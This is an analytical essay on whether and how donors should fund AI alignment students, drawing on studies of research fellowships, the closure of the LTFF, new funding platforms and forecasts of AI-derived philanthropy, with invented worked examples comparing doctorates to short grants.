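Runners-up mostly became research or teaching assistants. Graddy-Reed and colleagues assumed this for their whole sample, and their survey of students and advisers supported it. They also cite an earlier sample of 562 graduate students, only one of whom had won other competitive funding from NIH. So runners-up rarely found another fellowship, but their departments and advisers still paid them.

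At today's price of $159,000 a fellowship, each additional doctorate would cost

$159,000 ÷ 0.025 = $6.4 million.

Within two standard errors, the cost per additional doctorate could be anywhere from under $4 million to over $20 million. Nobody would pay that much for one more doctorate alone, and the figure leaves out whatever departments did with the assistantship money they saved. But a funder that credited its grant for every fellow who graduated would greatly overstate the grant's effect, because about 82% of the runners-up also completed their doctorates.

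Even these small estimates may be too high. NSF's reviewers read references and research statements, which the matching left out, so the winners may already have been better. The two groups published at similar rates before the award, but this is weak evidence that they were equally good, because only 7% of the sample had published anything by then.

The fellowship increased publications among less prolific students but not among those in the top tenth of their division for publications, although the estimate for the top tenth is based on only 184 people. In an earlier study of the life sciences by some of the same researchers, most of the benefit went to students who had not published before they applied. Both findings fit the idea that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help.

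None of these figures measures whether the fellowship changed what people studied, which is what an alignment funder would most want to know. A few comments from the survey suggest that it sometimes did. One fellow called the award key to choosing their own research directions, and an adviser said that a student's fellowship was an opportunity to take the laboratory's research in a new direction. The adviser's comment supports the argument that a student with her own money can draw a professor into a new subject.

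The fellowship raised the chance of publishing with an adviser by about four percentage points, despite a worry that fellows would lose touch with their advisers because they didn't have to work for them. But one fellow whose department didn't support the proposal found the award isolating. An alignment student in a department where nobody cares about the subject could easily have the same experience.

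### A grant as a credential

The Dutch research council awards €250,000 "Veni" grants to people who recently finished a doctorate. It followed its rankings of applicants strictly, so its data allow a cleaner comparison of winners and losers than NSF's. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers and found large differences in their careers. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success.

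Later, 26% of the narrow winners won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more from the four large Dutch and European competitions that the researchers tracked, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But the winners had no measurable advantage in publications or citations.

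Part of the gap arose because some losers gave up on later competitions. Only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and the researchers ruled out the explanation that the rest had left academia or the country. Of those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all losers would have won the grant, rather than 10%. On this rough calculation, discouragement explains five of the sixteen percentage points, and the rest comes from the higher success rate among winners who applied.

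The losers in these competitions didn't replace the missing grants, but they published as much as the winners, so they must have found some way to keep working. Dividing €250,000 by the nine-point difference in professorships gives a cost of about €2.8 million per additional professor. The Netherlands presumably gained no professorships, because somebody else would have had the post.

An alignment funder might still think this worthwhile. If a permanent post goes to an alignment researcher instead of someone in an unrelated field, alignment gains a professor even though the university has no more staff. Professors also recruit students, and their time is worth ten times a scientist's in the CAIS model. But the Veni grant impresses Dutch appointment committees because they know how hard it is to win. A grant from a fund they have never heard of would probably not impress them.

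The effect may also be unusually large in the Netherlands. A later analysis of 109,624 applications to 14 programmes, run by six funders in Canada and Europe, found that 26% of early-career winners went on to receive later-career funding from the same funder, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants close to the funding line, the gap shrank to 20% against 18%, and the analysis put the chance that there was no real advantage at about 9%. Early funding made no visible difference to these applicants' later citations.

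The effects of American training fellowships fall between these results. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* covers postdoctoral researchers who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008. It found that a fellowship raised their chance of later winning NIH research money by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and their chance of winning NIH's standard grant for independent researchers by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

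If discouragement is part of the problem, an alignment fund can reduce it at almost no cost by writing to its best rejected applicants and encouraging them to try again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Canada's health research agency gives bridge grants to some highly ranked but unsuccessful applicants, which may be one reason why early success mattered less there.

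A well-known 2019 study by Wang, Jones and Wang seems to point the other way. It reported that scientists who narrowly missed an early NIH grant and later applied again produced more influential work than the narrow winners. People have taken this as evidence that failure makes researchers stronger.

The losers' better record may only reflect which of them apply again. Suppose 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers are equally good, and half of each group writes an influential paper in the next five years. Forty winners apply again regardless of their success, but only 20 losers do, all from the successful half. Every loser who reapplies will then have an influential paper, compared with half of the winners who reapply, even though the rejection helped nobody.

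In the study of the six funders, narrow losers who reapplied had more highly cited work than narrow winners who reapplied. The difference disappeared when the researchers included people who never applied again. Rejecting a promising student to toughen her up would therefore be a mistake, although the same data don't suggest that rejection greatly reduced the average applicant's citations.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

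A funder that wants more alignment research could pay established scientists to change topic instead of training new ones. The economist Kyle Myers has estimated how much this costs in medical research. Besides funding projects on topics that scientists choose, NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. Myers looked at which scientists applied for this money and how closely each topic matched their earlier work.

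In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) infers from these choices how much more grant money scientists would need to work in a less familiar area. In a simplified example, if scientists were as willing to apply for $3 million in a slightly unfamiliar area as for $2 million in their own, an extra $1 million in grant money would make up for the unfamiliarity. His model also accounts for competition between applicants. He reports that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the direction of her work by 30%, a common amount of change from one project to the next. None of NIH's usual grants is that large.

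The exact cost of changing a scientist's research direction is uncertain. An early draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a modest change at an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. The published abstract of Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, says only that even a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". But the main pattern is clear in the raw data. When scientists decided whether to apply, a topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered far more than the amount of money on offer, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

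The $4 million pays for research, so the funder gets some work for it as well as a change of topic. Myers found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them tend to be more productive. But at the CAIS price of $250,000 for a doctorate, the same money would support 16 students, who have much less expertise to give up by changing topic.

We can compare the price with the UK-led Alignment Project, which funded 60 of more than 800 applications at an average of about $600,000. An applicant with no special reason for hope could expect at most

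60 ÷ 800 × $600,000 = $45,000.

If anything like Myers's estimate applies to AI, this was far too little to persuade hundreds of people to leave their fields. Most applicants were presumably close to alignment already, or cared about it for other reasons. The grants to economists and learning theorists therefore make sense, because these researchers can study alignment with the methods they already use. Persuading a specialist in an unrelated subject to start again with a grant would be much harder.

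It may well take less money to get computer scientists to change topic than biologists, who often depend on specialised equipment, samples and staff. A machine learning researcher can run a different experiment on the same processors. Some are also worried about AI and would like a reason to work on it. I would therefore not use $4 million as the cost of getting a machine learning professor to change topic, but the comparison between professors and students probably holds.

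Changes of topic may not last either. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. This fading matters less to a funder who expects powerful AI soon and so discounts later research at a high rate. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the first five years account for 67% of the value of a permanent change, compared with only 23% at a rate of 5%.

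Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays scientists simply to change direction. Career-transition grants pay individuals to do this, and the LTFF paid only $60,000 for Brian Porter to move from philosophy into alignment. These grants cost little because applicants already want to move and have no laboratory to redirect. Since they already want to move, some would have done so without the money.

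### Public and private money

The displacement formula covers one student and one alternative funder. Across a whole field, public and private money can affect each other in ways you can't see from a single application. A government might drive companies out of a subject by doing the work for them, or make discoveries that companies then spend money to develop.

In medicine the second effect seems to be larger. Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat used NIH's funding rules to estimate how its grants affect patenting by companies (listed in Myers 2024, *The Economics of Science*). In the version published in 2019, an extra $10 million of NIH money led to a net increase of about 2.7 company patents. The study counted patents, so it doesn't show whether companies also spent more on research.

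Drug companies had a strong reason to follow public funding with their own, since they can patent and sell products based on the research. AI companies have a similar reason to develop safety methods that also make their products more reliable. They have less reason to build on a study showing that their safety claims are false, so a grant for such a study is less likely to attract company money. The medical result also describes how companies responded to public money, whereas an EA funder mostly wants to know how universities and governments would respond to its grants.

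The source of money can also change the kind of work it produces. Graddy-Reed and colleagues summarise an earlier study of senior scientists, which found that money from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, produced research with more impact than federal money did. But the foundation's scientists were an elite group, and the terms of a grant may matter more than who pays for it. Researchers studying economics grants found a modest benefit and argued that applicants would have done the work without the grants.

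A study of engineers working under government contracts found that maintaining a relationship with the official in charge cut their academic output by 25%. An official may accept fewer papers in return for getting a particular problem solved, and an alignment funder that insists on a topic accepts the same trade-off, so this finding alone is not a case against steering research.

### Applying the results to alignment grants

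The scientists in Jacob and Lefgren's data had laboratories, and the NSF runners-up had places on doctoral programmes, and both groups went on doing research when they were turned down. Someone who applies for a career-transition grant may be a programmer with a job in finance, and she may well stay in that job if she is turned down. Whether she does any alignment research at all could then depend on the grant, so it would be wrong to expect a 7% effect just because NIH's grants had one.

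These studies are a much better guide to grants for students whose doctorates are already funded. Like NSF runners-up, these students can fall back on university funding, which will probably last until they graduate. A funder should expect a grant to have little effect on whether they graduate, and should ask what they will do differently with the money.

Counting papers is misleading when a grant changes what a student works on. Suppose a student would publish five papers on medical imaging if funded by an assistantship, or five on detecting deception in language models if funded by a grant. A study that counted publications would find no effect, although the grant produced five alignment papers that would not otherwise exist. Counting papers can also overstate a grant's effect on alignment research, when the grant speeds up a student whose topic has little to do with alignment.

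Most of these grants date from before 2010, and machine learning has changed enormously since then, but the age of the evidence matters less than it might seem because professors still pay students through assistantships. Rejected applicants' other options have changed more. A good programmer whom a fund turns down in 2026 may find a company fellowship, which makes her more like a scientist with several possible funders. A philosopher who can't program has fewer such options, so the older results probably exaggerate how easily he could replace the money.

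Most of these studies also lack the data needed to settle whether grants displace other funding. The analysis of the six funders, for example, had data only on whether people applied again to the same funder, so it could not distinguish those who found money elsewhere from those who gave up. An alignment fund that follows its rejected applicants could do better by also asking who paid their living costs over the next two years and what they worked on during that time.

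## Is an extra dollar still worth giving now that more money is arriving?

An extra dollar goes to the best application a fund can't yet afford, so its value depends on how good that application is. When money was short, the LTFF turned away applicants it wanted to fund. If people who got rich from AI donate billions, the best applicant still without funding may be much weaker, or there may be too few people to read applications or supervise researchers.

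### The next grant when money was short

In August 2023 the LTFF had about $1 million in reserves and promises for the next six months and wanted $5 million. To show donors where their money would go, it invented some typical applications by blending real ones. The managers scored each real application from −5 to +5 and paid for those whose average score was above a threshold. The table gives examples from the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

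| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Highest | A year for a computer science PhD to look for new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Four months for a physics doctoral student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
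| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of theoretical research for a computer science PhD whose earlier training grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | A trip for a doctoral student to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't think mattered much ($2,000) |

The fund could already afford the physics student's grant, so an extra donation would have gone to someone like the master's graduate. If the fund had had $7 million, the extra donation would have gone to someone like the researcher whose first grant hadn't worked out.

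Linch Zhang, one of the managers, also said that a common borderline applicant was a student or recent graduate of a top university who wanted to do independent research. Often a mentor was excited about the project but the managers weren't. He thought the median application of this kind fell a little below a threshold of 2.5 and just above one of 2.0. Moving the threshold by half a point could therefore decide whether many of these applicants got money.

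The fund was asking for donations, so it had a reason to make its borderline grants look good. But the examples at the bottom of the table are unflattering, which makes the rest more believable. The managers also admitted that their scores were precise only near the threshold, since they had no reason to score an obvious yes or no carefully.

Open Philanthropy was adding $2 for every $1 that others gave. The LTFF told donors that this could make a gift worth one to three times its size, depending on what they thought of Open Philanthropy's other uses for the money. By the displacement formula, the match added nothing if Open Philanthropy would have spent its $2 equally well elsewhere.

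The borderline applicants seem to have been stronger a year later. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another list of invented cases, based on grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected. One applicant had already published in major machine learning venues and wanted $60,000 for six months of research on deception in language models. Another wanted $175,000 for three years of a doctorate on predicting how AI systems behave, or about $58,000 a year, roughly half the first applicant's yearly rate. A third, who had a full-time job, wanted $6,000 to do interpretability research at weekends.

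A funding bar can also rise because a funder finds something better to do with its money. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* gives an example from outside AI. The foundation at first wanted grants to produce benefits worth at least 100 times their cost, because it thought it could achieve that by giving cash to very poor people. When GiveWell found large unfunded health programmes, the foundation considered raising the bar to about 1,000 times. All 33 grants for which it had rough estimates passed the first bar, but only eight passed the second. In alignment, too, new money will lower the bar only if funding grows faster than the supply of good projects.

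*Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a post from July 2023, was an early sign of the shortage. Its writer, who was living on an LTFF grant, had heard for years that funders ran out of good people before they ran out of money. Then, within a month or two, the situation reversed. The writer concluded that grants for training and recruitment made much less sense, presumably because new researchers would be competing for money that was already short. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, but an LTFF manager confirmed in the comments that the fund needed money.

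One commenter traced the shortage to the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded AI safety generously. The commenter said FTX's money had encouraged people to start projects, and they then needed support from the remaining funders. Another commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants averaging $1.3 million, while the LTFF had made 135 averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy's staff had told another commenter that they had too few people to assess grants. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar, as a funder short of money would. It could have been short of both staff and money, and people are still arguing about the two explanations in 2026.

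### Why the LTFF closed

In the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave three reasons for closing it. Other grantmakers now run large programmes for technical research, career transitions and policy. He and the other managers had found more valuable things to do, such as Oliver Habryka's new funding platform. Some of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund.

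None of these reasons implies that small grants have stopped working, though the first suggests that someone else is more likely to make them. The third matters for students because some of the awkward grants were to individuals. The awkward grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh noticed he had begun to limit which grants he would consider. The fund's successor has the same host, so it may face the same difficulty, although EA Funds is trying to make such grants easier.

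The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and for projects that its managers would choose through Habryka's platform, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund. Parikh liked this split partly because the managers would not have to lower their standards much to spend the money. A fund that has to spend all its money by a fixed date may pay for applications it would normally reject.

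$0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants at the LTFF's average of about $42,000 each. EA Funds thinks the new fund could use several times as much. The new fund takes applications at any time, from individuals as well as organisations, and promises its first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Until then, donors can judge it only by its new managers' plans and past jobs.

Small donors are also losing Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is closing after a last round in late 2026. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the charity recommender approached eight possible replacements for the two closing funds, and only one, which works on nuclear weapons, was ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can will therefore hold much of the money its own fund receives from October until it has evaluated more funds in early 2027. An extra dollar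 given there this autumn may not help any student this academic year.

### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, lets donors choose projects themselves or follow evaluators whose judgement they trust. Each donor and evaluator ranks projects by how much good the next dollar would do, and can cap the total a project should receive. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one caps the project at $100,000 and the other at $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the last $50,000.

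The donors had tentatively offered about $24 million for the first round, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn if others matched it and about $2 million from the LTFF. Applications closed on 23 August 2026 and recommendations are due around 23 October, so it is too early to say how many students will get funding.

Splitting a grant is fair to the donors, but a new donor's money often pays for something other than the project it is credited to. Suppose a donor with $9 million has decided to give a student $40,000, and a donor with $3 million then offers to help fund her. If they split the grant in proportion to their budgets, the new donor pays $10,000 and the first donor pays $30,000. The student still gets $40,000, and the first donor has $10,000 more for the next project on its list. The new donor should therefore ask how good that next project is.

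Unusually, a new donor may be able to find out what their gift would add, because donors can simulate the round before they commit. They can compare the grants that would be made with and without their money, and the difference is the gift's marginal effect within the round. This is much better than guessing, but it leaves out what funders elsewhere would have done, and the other donors may change their rankings when they see the new money.

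The platform has some drawbacks for small grants. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which is $150 for a $7,500 student stipend and $20,000 for a $1 million grant to an organisation. Evaluators who care about their pay will spend their time on the organisation. Someone who applied on 24 August will wait about five months for an answer, which is too long for most students with a place to take up. Habryka has also found it almost impossible to send money to India or Russia, so students there will probably get nothing.

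Lightcone Commons tries to reduce the waiting by letting donors give selected people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people grants a student $10,000 and the next round allocates money to her, the $10,000 goes back into the grantmaker's budget. The student can therefore start work before the larger donors have decided. This arrangement resembles the LTFF's repayment agreement for David Krueger's laboratory.

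The platform doesn't solve conflicts of interest either. It waived its fees on the LTFF's money because Habryka belongs to both organisations. One reader pointed out that fees were the smaller problem, because in such a small field the people allocating money will often be friends or former colleagues of the recipients.

### How much money is coming?

The most widely quoted forecast comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. She also expects donations from Anthropic's employees and its seven co-founders, who have pledged 80% of their wealth. Altogether, she expects AI wealth to add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give.

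Donors can give much more or less than they intend to. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says he thinks the forecast is about the right size. He estimates that AI donors will have perhaps $400 billion for philanthropy and might spend a tenth of it, $40 billion, each year. But the total depends on the volatile valuations of two companies.

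Reich thinks the forecast could be far too high, because rich people have usually given away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, Berger's $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year. Donors can also put money in a donor-advised fund, which gives them the full tax benefit immediately but lets them leave the money there for decades. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich pointed out that some people never pay out anything, which an average doesn't show.

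He also thinks the forecast could be too low. Someone who expects AI to bring abundance within ten or twenty years has good reason to give sooner, while there are still problems money can help with. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is more sceptical. Its author, a philanthropy adviser, has heard similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's giving, and expects AI money to make less difference than people think.

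Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so money from those shares will come too late for a student who needs a stipend this winter.

Even a small share of the forecast would be a lot of money for this field. If 1% went to alignment, that would be $370 million a year under Ransohoff's lowest figure, and $60 million under the pessimistic $6 billion. The LTFF gave away less than $35 million in nine years across all its causes. The new donors could still miss students almost entirely if they gave only to large organisations.

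EA Funds argues that the prospect of more money is a reason to give now. Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for building the organisations that can use the money. Coefficient Giving recently raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more money from other donors later. EA Funds wants a similar increase for AI. The comparison is imperfect because GiveWell can direct extra money to large health programmes that already exist, while alignment has fewer projects ready to grow.

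The case for giving now doesn't depend on that comparison. Suppose $1,000 buys 10 units of good today but, because of new money, will buy only 5 in two years. A donor who invests the $1,000 at 7% a year will then have $1,145, enough to buy 5.7 units. If new money doesn't reduce what a dollar buys, the $1,145 will buy about 11.5 units, but these are worth only 7.3 units today if research loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay. Waiting makes sense mainly for a donor who expects to become much better at choosing grants, or who thinks safety research will be more useful later.

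### If money isn't scarce, what is?

EA Funds thinks the field will soon be short of organisations. It argues that people with good ideas take safe jobs because raising money for a new project takes months and may fail. Whether a pilot goes ahead often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders don't make grants that small. On this view, a small grant is valuable because it can start a project that will later be able to use a large one.

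As a rough example, suppose one in twenty $25,000 grants leads to an organisation that employs ten researchers. Each organisation then costs $500,000 in first grants, or $50,000 per research post, before salaries. That is a good price if richer donors are ready to pay the salaries but have nobody to fund, and a bad one if the organisation hires its researchers from others that do equally good work.

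This argument is weaker for paying one more student. EA Funds says there are already many ways to find and train people, including upskilling grants. If the shortage is in jobs, another trained person may just add to the competition for the same ones. The grant is worth more if the student might start something herself, or if she has a skill that employers can't find.

There may also be a gap between training and a first job. By late 2024 the LTFF was moving away from beginners and towards people who were mid-career or already had some training. More than two thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort were applying to it, many with strong applications. These fellows already have a research project and a mentor who knows their work, so a few months' stipend could be more useful to them than to a newcomer. But they are also the people companies are most likely to hire.

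Another view is that there are too few grantmakers, the people who decide where money goes. The recruitment appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that if a funder hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. One commenter found this puzzling and offered to name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million. If the commenter is right, the funder's bar is too high or its process is too slow, and a donor could give to those organisations directly.

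A shortage of grantmakers would explain why large funders neglect even good small grants. If every application takes ten hours to assess, a grantmaker can give away $100,000 an hour in grants of $1 million, but only $1,000 an hour in grants of $10,000. The small grant would have to do more than 100 times as much good per dollar to be a better use of the grantmaker's time. A large funder may therefore be right to turn away an excellent student whom a donor with less money and some free time should fund.

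Parikh thinks the field's main shortage is people who notice important things that others have missed and act on them, rather than time to assess applications. He argues that full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or running organisations to notice such things. If he is right, hiring more of them will get applicants faster answers, but they may still not fund the unusual student whom everyone else has overlooked.

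The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) experience suggests that a funder can be short of both money and time to evaluate applications. SFF planned to give $14 million to $28 million in its main round this year. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped choose the grants, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the applications were much better than in earlier years and that he would have been happy to give vastly more to the applicants he chose. But he and his colleagues were supposed to spend 30 hours on over 200 applications, less than nine minutes each. He spent longer and still felt very short of time.

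Extra money in such a round would have gone to organisations that Mowshowitz had already assessed and liked, so it would not have helped a student whom nobody had time to read about. When assessors are this busy, a donor who wants to help students could fund people whom someone competent has already vetted, such as those near the top of a fellowship's waiting list.

Mentors may be harder to find than any of these. In 2023 a commenter guessed that most safety professors were already supervising as many students as they could, since they would otherwise admit more. If a mentor will take three students with or without the grant, a stipend for one of them only changes which three the mentor takes. The funder can check for this by asking the mentor whether the place would stay empty without the money.

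Some donors also say that research charities are well funded while political advocacy is still short of money. They would like small donors to move to advocacy, partly because gifts to it are often not tax-deductible and large foundations face limits on funding it. This alternative use of the money raises the standard a student's application has to meet, even though her research is no less valuable.

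Finally, a lot more money could make the research worse. Asked what would happen if alignment received $100 billion a year, the 2023 post's author predicted that weak researchers would soon outnumber good ones, and that the field would reward whatever the typical researcher admired. The author thought cancer research had survived something like this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work. Alignment has no such test. A commenter replied that the field was still smaller than linguistics, so the danger was a long way off. One more student can't do this kind of damage, but a programme that pays for thousands might, so a funder should watch the average quality of its grantees as it grows.

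### Does long training still pay if AI progress is fast?

A doctorate begun next autumn would end in 2032. If AI systems are doing most safety research by then, or the most important decisions have already been made, much of the training will have been wasted. A six-month grant carries less of this risk because the recipient could be working in the field by mid-2027.

Suppose a doctorate costs $250,000 and takes five years, during which the student does a fifth of a full researcher's work each year. She then works as a full researcher. A six-month grant costs $30,000 and produces no research while it lasts. Its recipient then has a one-in-five chance of getting a research job, where he does half as much research as someone with a doctorate. Neither would have worked on safety without the funding. The table gives the years of research per $1 million for each option, depending on how long human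 research continues to matter.

| Human research matters for | Doctorate | Six-month grant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.4 | 8 |
| 5 years | 4 | 15 |
| 10 years | 24 | 32 |
| 20 years | 64 | 65 |

With these inputs, which are all invented, the short grant is more than three times as good as the doctorate if human research matters for only three or five more years. The two are about equal at twenty years, and the doctorate is better only beyond about 21. If the short grant's chance of success is one in ten, the doctorate is better beyond about six and a half years. The ranking depends as much on the short grant's chance of success as on the speed of AI.

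Most people are unsure how much time is left. If a funder thinks five years and twenty years are equally likely, the expected result per $1 million is 34 years of research for the doctorate and 40 for the short grant. Of the doctorate's 34 years, 32 come from the case in which AI progress is slow. Funding a doctorate can therefore be reasonable even for someone who thinks it will quite likely be too late.

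But a year of research may be worth more if little time is left, because fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem. If a year is worth five times as much in the five-year case, the doctorate's score rises to 42 and the short grant's to 70. A funder that accepts this should prefer short grants, even if it puts the chance of slow progress at 50%.

The funder can also reduce the risk by paying for a doctorate one year at a time. If the student's field changes after two years, she can leave for a job or a fellowship, and the funder keeps the remaining $150,000. But a university may not admit her without a promise of full funding, and she may be reluctant to try an ambitious project if she has to justify her funding every year. Promising to pay for all five years, with an agreed way for her to leave early, would avoid most of these problems.

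EA Funds worries that people who can't get a quick grant will take safer options, such as a doctorate. This is a loss if the person was ready to start something useful. Someone who wasn't ready may be better off doing the doctorate, particularly if a university pays and a good supervisor has room for them.

Automation also affects what a student should learn. A researcher might spend four fifths of her time writing code and running experiments, and the rest choosing questions and working out whether the results mean anything. If AI does the coding and experiments for her, she can complete five times as many projects, and each hour of her judgement is worth about five times as much. Somebody who can only write the code will have much less to offer.

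This argument favours training that includes a lot of practice at choosing and criticising research over a course in programming. That is a problem for anyone who expects fast progress, because judgement seems to take the longest to learn. Adam Gleave argued for the doctorate on the grounds that a student needs years of a mentor's comments to develop judgement. People with good judgement are also useful in alignment because the AI systems producing the research may be the ones whose honesty is in doubt. But AI may also become good at choosing questions, and a student halfway through learning to check its work may not be much use yet.

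If AI can do useful safety research, money may become scarce again. Unlike a student, computing doesn't need a mentor or a job at the end, so funders could spend far more on it than on training before running out of places to put the money. A funder with $60,000 could then choose between a student's stipend for a year and computing for a researcher who already knows what questions to ask. The best argument for funding the student would be that someone has to decide which of the results to believe.
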